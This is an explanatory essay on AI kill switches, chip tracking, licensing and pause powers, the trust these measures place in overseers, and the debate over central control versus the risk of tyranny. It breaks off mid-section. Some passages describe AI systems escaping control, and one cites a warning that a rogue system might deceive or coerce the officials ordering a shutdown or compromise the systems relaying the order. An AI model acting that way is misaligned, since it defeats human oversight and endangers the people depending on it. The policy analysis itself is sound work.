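# What AI shutdown, chip-tracking, licensing and pause measures assume about the people who control them

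## How the measures work and where they rely on trust

AI oversight measures are laws and technical devices that let someone monitor, license or stop the most powerful AI systems. Their supporters want them as insurance against a catastrophe, above all one in which people lose control of a system they have built. Most proposals are for kill switches, the tracking of AI chips, licensing, or a standing power to pause development. All of these give power to an overseer, which may be a government, a company or an international body. They work as intended only if the overseer uses that power honestly, competently and for its stated purpose. Supporters often leave this trustworthy-overseer assumption unstated.

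Most of the proposals address misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and causes a catastrophe. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers (the model's weights) until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model that scores well in training can still behave in ways nobody wanted once it is in use. This matters more as companies let models act as agents that run code and use accounts. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study of whether US officials could cut the electricity to a rogue AI system, uses a definition of "loss of control" from the think tank RAND, in which human oversight fails to hold an autonomous, general-purpose AI in check, with possibly catastrophic results. The study distinguishes this from misuse by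 a human operator and from ordinary breakdown, because in those cases there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training them takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, the compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The paper says governments use compute to regulate AI partly because large-scale training is hard to hide, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Governments can also withhold chips far more easily than data or algorithms, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. The paper acknowledges that controlling compute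 becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less of it. Stopping a finished model is even harder. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model to users takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

### The four kinds of measure

A kill switch combines the technical means to stop an AI model or cut off its users with the authority to do so. The idea comes from industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term for anything from blocking one internet address to disconnecting a whole data centre. It also notes that the party with technical control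 of the switch may not be the developer. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would leave the switches in companies' hands. Companies would have to keep the ability to disable their own models and obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*). The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

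Chip tracking lets an overseer see where AI chips are and, ideally, who is using them. One method, location verification, estimates a chip's position from how long it takes to answer trusted servers. The US government wants it chiefly to catch smugglers who take chips to China in breach of US export controls. Some plans to prevent AI catastrophe also include chip tracking, because records of who holds large numbers of chips would help an overseer work out who could train a frontier model.

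Licensing forbids anyone from training or releasing a model without an authority's permission. The model stays off until an official acts, whereas a model subject to a kill switch runs until an official acts. An official too lazy or frightened to act therefore holds up harmless models under licensing, but leaves a dangerous one running under a kill switch. Heim and colleagues describe a speculative hardware version of licensing in which several parties share a cryptographic "start switch" and decide by digital votes and vetoes whether a risky training run may begin.

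Pause authority is a standing legal power to halt AI development or deployment generally, rather than just one system. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults said that development should be paused, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a temporary pause on advanced AI development. A legislature that votes for one pause of fixed length sets the timing itself, whereas a pause authority lets an official decide when the halt begins and, more importantly for the question of trust, when it ends.

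### Five steps, and what each requires of the overseer

Whoever uses one of these measures must gather information, judge it, give an order, ensure it is carried out, and submit to review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers all five steps. A company that learns of a "covered incident" involving its model has 15 days to report it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, decides whether an incident has occurred and may then order a proportionate response. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and confirm that it has complied, which the department then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company also has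 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court in Washington.

This design relies heavily on trust in two ways. Much of the information comes from the company under oversight, which has reasons to report late or understate an incident. The person who gives the order is also the first to review it. Both features have a reason, since the company usually knows about an incident first and a dangerous system could do harm during a legal dispute. But a wrongful order takes effect as quickly as a justified one, and a court that later strikes it down cannot give users back the service they lost.

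The table sets out what has to be true of the overseer for each measure to work as its supporters intend.

| Step | Kill switch | Chip tracking | Licensing | Pause authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Learns of incidents in time | Collects only what it needs and keeps it secure | Can check applicants' claims | Sees the whole field, state projects included |
| Judging it | Can tell a runaway system from a bug or an unwelcome product | Can tell smuggling from a false reading | Holds allies and critics to one standard | Can tell when the general danger starts and ends |
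| Giving the order | Picks the narrowest stop that works | Acts on diversion, not on dislike of the owner | Refuses only on safety grounds | Halts its own projects too |
| Carrying it out | Can reach whoever controls the system | Has inspectors to follow up leads | Can find unlicensed training | Can enforce the halt on everyone, abroad as well |
| Reviewing it | Lifts a mistaken order | Corrects and deletes records | Gives reasons and hears appeals | Gives up the power when the reason lapses |

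Roughly speaking, a pause requires more of the overseer than a shutdown does. An overseer with a kill switch has to be right about one system, while one with the authority to pause AI development has to be right about an entire industry and then give up that authority. Chip tracking appears to require less, since the overseer mostly receives data. Even so, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report on location verification, recommends that a government-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The report predicts that the method will produce leads for inspectors and warns that its shortcomings have had too little attention.

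### Honesty, competence and the right to act

"Trustworthy" combines honesty, competence and legitimacy, and an overseer can have some of these properties without the others. An honest overseer uses a control for its stated purpose and does not hide its actions. A competent one judges correctly and gives orders that work. A legitimate one has the right to rule on a matter, which is distinct from having the power to do so.

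Suppose an engineer at a provincial electricity regulator finds that an AI agent in a local data centre is breaking into hospital networks. She checks the evidence with two colleagues and it holds up. She has nothing to gain and keeps a full record. She telephones the power company, whose staff know her and cut the data centre's power at her request. The agent stops and the hospitals recover. Although she is honest and right about the agent, she has no right to act. No law gives an electricity regulator any say over software, and nobody answerable to the data centre's other customers has decided that an engineer should make such a choice. Those customers, among them a bank and a weather service, lose their service without warning or a hearing.

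Many people would forgive her, since emergencies excuse a good deal. But if calls like hers became the normal procedure, the power company would have no rule for refusing an official who was mistaken or lying.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI system. They add that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. A new statute could supply the legal authority, but it would not by itself settle whether that authority is legitimate, because a frontier model may have users in dozens of countries whose citizens had no part in passing the statute. It would also do nothing to make the officials more competent.

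### Four ways the assumption fails

Incompetence can make any of the measures fail. Disputes over trust are mostly about other failures, in which the control works as its holder wants but the holder misuses it.

An overseer is captured when the interests it is meant to oversee, or a faction, control it. Capture rarely requires bribery. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A panel advising the state's governor has suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. That would ease the pressure on auditors but make the officials more worth capturing. A captured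 overseer typically withholds orders or issues them only against a favoured company's rivals.

A government that turns authoritarian can use these controls for purposes that have nothing to do with safety. Officials might cut off a newspaper's access to AI tools or refuse a licence to a company whose owner funds the opposition. Heim and colleagues favour governing compute but acknowledge that it could entrench authoritarian regimes and give officials more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour. This is hard to guard against because the legislators who vote for a control cannot know who will hold it in fifteen years.

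The overseer may also cause the catastrophe. A government could build a dangerous system in its own laboratories, or use an obedient one to seize power, while holding the only authority to stop either. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, so a system that does exactly what a malicious operator intended falls outside the definition. The bill also covers only operators that offer a system to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which would leave out a government laboratory working for its own government.

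The last failure can happen even when the overseer means well. An outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, uses theft or deception to gain access meant only for the authorities. Opponents of chip tracking raise this risk, as in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The outsider could even be the AI system that the control is meant to stop. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that relay the order.

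A remedy for one of these failures can be useless against another, or make it worse. Court review restrains a government that oversteps only if the government obeys its courts, and it doesn't protect against a stolen password. Dividing a key among several holders protects against a thief or a single corrupt official. But if every holder must agree before a system can be stopped, one captured holder can keep it running.

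### Total power and extra power

A state's total power includes its police, courts, taxes, export rules and, in the last resort, its army. The extra power of a new control is the difference between what the state could do with it and without it. Only that difference counts against adopting the control, but arguments about abuse often treat everything a government could do to an AI company as the control's effect. The abuse-of-oversight risk, the risk that somebody uses a control built for AI safety to gain, keep or misuse power, should also be measured by the difference the control makes.

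US law already gives the Commerce Department broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The proposed Chip Security Act would give the department more information by making chipmakers track where their products are. The Remote Access Security Act would extend its authority to the renting of computing power in overseas data centres. The department has also used export controls on models. In June 2026, before anyone had introduced the kill-switch bill, it restricted access to two Anthropic models, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* mentions.

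A kill-switch law could matter even if officials can already reach the same result by other means, because a power they can use in an hour differs in practice from one that takes weeks of litigation. It could also target one user more precisely than export controls can. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would have to be able to suspend any single account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of law or of the model's terms of service. An emergency order could require that suspension, but only after a covered incident. Even so, a breach of the terms of service is far less serious than a catastrophe. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects the shutdown power to be "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion, but he doesn't estimate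 how much power the law would add.

A measure can also reduce the power officials already have. The AI Overwatch Act, another proposal that The Standard describes, would reduce the Commerce Department's discretion by giving Congress a larger part in reviewing changes to chip export rules. A shutdown law with a narrow trigger, a duty to report to Congress and a way to challenge orders in court could similarly limit a power that officials now improvise from older statutes, but only if they could no longer use those statutes instead. The kill-switch bill as introduced adds a section to the Homeland Security Act and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged, so a government that disliked the new limits could keep using those powers.

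## The view that strong central control is worth the risk of abuse

Some people support central control even though they accept that an overseer may abuse it, because they expect the alternative to be worse and possibly irreversible. The broadest statement of their case is about dangerous technology in general, and AI plays only a small part in it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and that a technology cannot be un-invented once it exists.

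Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If a government banned physics research, the students it shut out would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. If it confiscated glass and batteries, some people would hide theirs. Civilisation could not survive if even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and feared no punishment.

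Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, with many actors self-interested and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but considers it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

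Bostrom sees little hope of changing everyone's motives, and he expects secrecy to delay the danger at best. That leaves two general remedies: policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what the wearer was doing, and an official would review anything suspicious and could send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

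He concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also accepts that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, its rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Even a system that officials built and left on standby would carry the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". His argument requires those in control to be competent far more than it requires them to be legitimate. He writes that, in theory, a superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else.

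Bostrom suggests possible safeguards against these dangers, such as requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate. He doesn't estimate how well this would work. He also suggests that a well-meant project begun in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it could pre-empt a cruder project that a frightened government would start in a crisis. Even if the project raised the risk, he says, that might be worth accepting. He doesn't reach a verdict, but he thinks it may be prudent to begin with narrow measures, such as tracking key materials and equipment in biotechnology.

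He says the strength of his case is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so its sceptics matter. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and points to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

### What a halt would require

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and his colleague Nate Soares are confident that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim this would happen even if a well-meaning company or a democratic government built it. They therefore want an international halt, rather than for the right side to build it first.

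*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by three of the institute's researchers, lists 35 measures in six groups that authorities would need in order to impose a halt. The paper is a technical catalogue, so the last column of the table is this report's inference from what officials would have to do.

| Group | What the authorities would do | What this would stop | What it demands of the state |
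|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Follow shipments, gather chips in registered data centres, inspect them | Secret stockpiles of computing power | A complete, secure register and inspectors who refuse bribes |
| Chip manufacturing | Watch for new factories, restrict equipment, close plants | Growth in the supply of AI chips | Readiness to close profitable plants at home |
| Compute monitoring | Cap training runs, watch or switch off data centres | The training of dangerous models and, where necessary, their use | Skill in telling workloads apart, and no prying into customers' business |
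| Other monitoring | Test models, put auditors inside companies, protect whistleblowers, spy | Concealment of dangerous capabilities | Willingness to hear bad news, and restraint in spying |
| Limits on proliferation | Secure model weights, restrict their public release | Copies that nobody can recall | Fairness about who gets access |
| Research controls | Track key researchers, ban some lines of work, monitor computers | Better algorithms that make small stocks of chips dangerous | The ability to tell dangerous research from unwelcome research |

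Barnett and colleagues also grade how ready each measure is. Espionage, tracking researchers, data-centre inspections and whistleblower protections get the top grade because they face no technical obstacle. The bottom grade goes to chip features that would report a chip's location or limit its use, and to AI auditors that could detect forbidden work while keeping everything else private. A halt imposed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, informers and spies, and on the honesty of the people who direct them.

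The amount of trust a halt needs also depends on the plan. Barnett and colleagues compare five. Their Chip Production Moratorium would stop the manufacture of new AI chips worldwide. Rival states can watch the few dozen advanced factories that make these chips for themselves, so nobody would need to know what existing chips are computing. They think this could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came early enough, and they cite forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute will grow a hundredfold by 2030. In their Last-minute Wake-up plan, governments act only after AI has done substantial harm. By then they may have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and ban some research. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, combines licensing with a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades, while Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on limits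 enforced through the chips and on stricter liability. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, has states deter one another from building destabilising systems by threatening sabotage, with no common overseer.

An appendix covers emergencies. If a rogue system is running only in known data centres, switching it off is technically fairly simple. If it has spread to personal computers, finding every copy may be impossible. The paper proposes further research into last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. Officials who used such measures would have to judge correctly both the threat from the AI and the harm to hospitals and water pumps in the area.

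### Kill switches for companies, governments and the world

The campaign group ControlAI wants shutdown powers at every level. Its paper *An AI 'Kill Switch'* starts with an engineer who sees her company's model helping criminals or acting on its own and has no quick way to stop it. If the model belongs to another company, she may need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. A government kill switch would let a regulator stop several companies at once. Under the international version, a leader with evidence that models trained with a certain amount of compute are catastrophically dangerous would alert other leaders. They would then all shut down systems near that level.

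ControlAI compares this to the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which operators test every hour. It proposes similar drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Drills would show whether an order gets through, but not whether the person giving it is honest, and the proposal doesn't cover what happens if a holder misuses the switch. The international version is especially vulnerable to misuse because a leader could invent an alarm to hold back a rival, and other leaders who suspected a trick might ignore a real one.

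### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and obtain its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive people. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Some current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled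 Congress.

The sponsors talk mostly about abuse by private actors. Sanders said in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Casar raised a broader worry about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors' published outlines of the bill mention no limits on the department itself, but they are only about a page long and could easily omit limits that the bill contains. They mention expert advisers, who might improve the department's judgement but would have no evident power to overrule it.

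The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence during September, which could make the ban harder for officials to abuse. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sanders' office, covered AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". An official could stretch "undermining" to include a model that helps people organise protests. The announcement of the finished bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to overthrowing the federal government. It also describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, while the early summary included AI that only matched it across a broad range.

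Critics on the right have focused on the department. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column published before the bill was introduced, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but warns that a cabinet-level regulator could become politicised. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." A secretary he chose could end the pause by quickly writing weak rules, while a later president's secretary could prolong it by never finishing them.

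### A danger that everyone shares

An official who misuses a chip register harms his opponents, but a misaligned AI system that escaped human control could kill him and his supporters too. Advocates of central control infer that even a bad government has a strong reason to use these powers properly when it matters most.

But rulers can share a danger and still fail to act on it, and Bostrom's own history of the Cold War is the best evidence. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Disarming would have removed most of the risk and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. AI may be even more tempting than nuclear weapons, because a ruler can believe that his own project is the safe one and that the first to succeed will dominate the rest. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in the same week, as Roll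 Call reported. According to ControlAI, AI companies reason similarly, each saying that if it stopped, somebody more dangerous would carry on.

Bostrom answers that common interest has failed because nobody can enforce it, so the world needs institutions that can compel states. Barnett and colleagues would rely partly on rivals checking one another, as in their chip moratorium. Either might work, but both give up the inference that a shared danger is a reason to trust any particular government. The case then depends on somebody being able to restrain the governments, including the ones that proposed the halt.

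### How much of the power is new

Casar says cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". His bill's penalties resemble existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and ControlAI points out that governments already keep such weapons out of private hands by controlling uranium. The argument is that states can already license, inspect, spy and imprison, so an AI kill switch would add little to their power.

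This may hold for a register of chip shipments, but not for everything on MIRI's list. Barnett and colleagues themselves call the measures a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development". Democracies do not ordinarily track where scientists are and whom they work for, or monitor their computers to enforce a ban on a line of research. A government that built such a system for AI researchers could easily extend it to other scientists.

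Barnett and colleagues reply that targeted oversight now should be compared with what governments would do later. Once companies have released dangerous AI, controlling it would take far more invasive measures and might not be possible at all, so acting early could mean less intrusion overall. Bostrom's point about calm times and crises is similar. Both replies assume that early controls would replace harsher ones. A frightened government might instead add the harsher controls to the early ones, and its existing registers and inspectors would make that easier.

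### Outliving a bad government

The strongest argument for central control is that people can vote out, overthrow or outlast a bad government, but they cannot recover from extinction. It is strong because someone who accepts it can think abuse quite likely and still favour the controls. Whether the controls are worth the risk depends on how likely abuse and extinction each are.

The weak point of this view is that some tyrannies might never end. Past dictatorships have lost wars, split from within or fallen behind freer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, and total surveillance could expose any conspiracy before it became dangerous. Bostrom counts the permanent ruin of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. A permanent tyranny could therefore be an existential catastrophe too, like the disaster used to justify the controls.

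Supporters of a halt can reasonably reply that advanced AI is what could make a tyranny permanent. Barnett and colleagues include authoritarian lock-in among the dangers that a halt would reduce. A dictator with a chip register but no superintelligence still needs soldiers and clerks, who might refuse his orders, and he still grows old. This reply works only if the halt also applies to those who oversee it. It does not support Bostrom's Panopticon, which relies on AI software for much of its surveillance.

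The argument from extinction also doesn't cover every disaster that Bostrom wants to prevent. He counts an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, but the survivors could rebuild, as people can after a dictatorship. Supporters of central control can't argue that such a disaster would be permanent, so they have to argue on other grounds that it would be worse than the tyranny they are risking.

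## The view that central control is the greater danger

Many opponents of central control agree that some disasters are permanent, but they fear that the controls themselves could cause one. In their view, a regime strong enough to stop AI everywhere could also entrench a tyranny.

### Who would run the controls

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj disputes the choice that supporters of a halt often present, between a large risk of catastrophe and a delay that hardly matters in the long run. The blogger argues that whether the delay is safe depends on how governments bring it about. Controlling the world's compute would take severe measures, and because compute is so important, whoever ran the controls would have great power. They might use it to create a permanently authoritarian society, which the blogger thinks could be worse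 than no future at all. The blogger's personal judgement, given without a supporting estimate, is that such measures would probably create more risk than they prevent.

thedavidsj considers it especially dangerous to set up compute controls during rapid democratic backsliding, because politicians would be more likely to use them to lock in their own power. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts and a free press, usually by an elected government. A supporter of a halt could accept this argument and still refuse to wait, because Barnett and colleagues expect late controls to be more invasive than early ones, and nobody knows whether weakened courts and parliaments will recover before AI becomes dangerous.

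The blogger thedavidsj, who claims to have played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, also rejects supporters' comparison of AI chip controls to uranium controls. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that it goes only to power stations without knowing how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and there is no known way to identify the dangerous ones while keeping everyone else's work private. thedavidsj spent months looking for one. Barnett and colleagues, who want a halt, also put AI auditors that could do this in their least-ready category.

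Their Chip Production Moratorium would avoid the problem, but it would deny new AI chips to hospitals and weather services as well as to AI companies. Other versions could affect people's home computers. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten fears having to register a powerful home workstation, or owning chips that restrict what it can do.

A reader who commented on the "Draconian measures" post took its argument further. The reader argued that nuclear treaties failed to stop North Korea and data centres are smaller, so an authority over AI would have to be more invasive. It would need to be able to win a nuclear war against large countries that refused to comply, and it would need AI to sift through its sensor data. The reader concluded that it would become an AI-powered world government. The blogger accepted the gist of this but not every detail.

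The comment assumes that a control must work on every country to be worth having. Nuclear controls failed in North Korea, but most countries still have no nuclear weapons, and the inspectors have not come to rule any country. An AI treaty that tolerated a few failures could give its enforcers similarly modest powers. Whether such a treaty would be enough depends on how much harm one unlicensed project could do, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can't tolerate even one such project.

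thedavidsj doesn't deny misalignment risk and supports some export controls, as well as rules that make sellers of computing power check who their customers are. The objection is to controls so severe that their holder could not be removed.

### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan made a more general version of this argument in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state.

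These regimes did not last long. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan recalls that Nazi Germany lost a war within thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether the regimes' short duration was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

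Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime survives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith. A world government could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative. He therefore sees great danger in technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and in political movement towards world government.

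North Korea is a partial counterexample. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and has passed power from father to son twice, despite having South Korea next door. Isolation has made the country poor, much as Caplan's argument implies, but North Korea shows that a regime can survive such poverty for a long time.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours applies the argument to AI in *Stable totalitarianism*. It lists outside competition, resistance at home and the death of leaders as three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes. A ruler could use AI-assisted surveillance to find anyone at home or abroad who was gaining the strength to resist. He could also leave an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death.

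Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent. The two figures are closer than they look, since a 5 per cent risk spread evenly over ten centuries is about half a per cent in each. Both sources admit they are guessing, and both figures cover every route to tyranny, including conquest. They count against a chip register only if the register would make one of those routes easier. The 80,000 Hours figure is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects people to resist, so a control that made resistance harder would raise it.

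Caplan is especially worried that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes his chapter's claim that moderation and inaction are underrated. Countries that did nothing about poverty often grew rich gradually, while those that waged total war on it often starved. This is good evidence about problems that leave time to learn, but much weaker evidence about a danger that might be sudden and final. By calling the worries overblown, Caplan also assumes the point his opponents dispute. He doesn't claim that a global tyranny is imminent, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

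80,000 Hours agrees with him that totalitarians could capture strong international bodies. But it thinks the world may need such bodies to manage catastrophic risks, and admits it doesn't know how to balance the two dangers.

### What the critics would do instead

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objects to concentrated power whether or not it leads to a world government. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power unsustainably and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He wants openness, humility and broad consultation, with policies that people can revise as they learn more. He also favours open-source models, which anyone can download, study and alter. If a model turned out to be dangerous, researchers everywhere could examine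 it and work on defences, but nobody could recall it once the public had copies.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, chip export controls and bans on publishing model weights. They expect enforcement to become more draconian as training gets cheaper. They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of applications run on the same few models, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that a society that relies on containment is badly prepared for when somebody steals a model's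 weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training rather than in the model. They think better-protected infrastructure would also be the main defence against a misaligned system. They would add early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and several competing regulators. They accept that machines sometimes have to be stopped. They approve of the circuit breakers that halt trading when markets fall too fast, which regulators extended after the Flash Crash of 2010, and they expect anyone whose robot broke the law on an errand to shut it down immediately. But they want control at the lowest level that works, which is usually the person or company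 using the system.

They acknowledge that their position depends heavily on their forecast. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk whose true probability might be zero, and concede that competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore advise policymakers to promote competition and open models cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can change course quickly only if it already has some of what central control requires, such as knowledge of where the large data centres are and a lawful way to stop them. Being ready may therefore require building part of the system that the two men advise against.

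Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, takes the danger from advanced AI more seriously but distrusts most plans to deal with it. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he complained in a 2023 essay that too many plans give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope they will use it wisely. His alternative is d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect everyone without putting anyone in charge. The "d" can also stand for decentralised or differential. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, introduced a programme that included computer security, defence against disease, better public information and decentralised AI. Better computer security, for example, would make it harder for an AI agent to break into a hospital's systems.

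Buterin points to smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer as problems that one generation of technology caused and a later one helped fix. All three built up over years, and people survived to work on them. An AI system that defeated the first generation of defences might prevent people from building a second. His programme therefore works best if the defences arrive before the danger, which is a reason to start early. The programme doesn't rule out a kill switch as a backup.

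Adam Thierer, the critic of the kill-switch bill, is mainly concerned with the drawbacks of global control. Commenting on proposals in Congress, he says some policymakers risk replacing a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI with a very real one, authoritarian government control over computing and science. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) recommends continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies. According to R Street's summary of the study, a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, and pauses are largely futile because no major power will restrain itself while its adversaries advance. Treaties and sanctions could still help against some malicious uses. If a foreign company's system were attacking hospitals, other governments could press that company's government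 to act, but no global authority could order the company to stop.

Thierer's two objections are in tension. If the great powers will never agree to a global regulator, nobody will be able to use one to rule the world. He could reply that a failed attempt would still do damage, because each government would keep the powers over computing it had acquired at home. That is plausible, but it supports a fear of abuse by national governments, which voters, courts and foreign competition can still limit, rather than a fear of permanent world tyranny.

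### Wide access and those who would seize power

If everyone can use powerful AI, so can people who want to overthrow a democracy. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on how a leader might take over a country with AI's help, acknowledges that a head of government could use AI to consolidate power faster, while other people could use it to monitor him, respond and coordinate.

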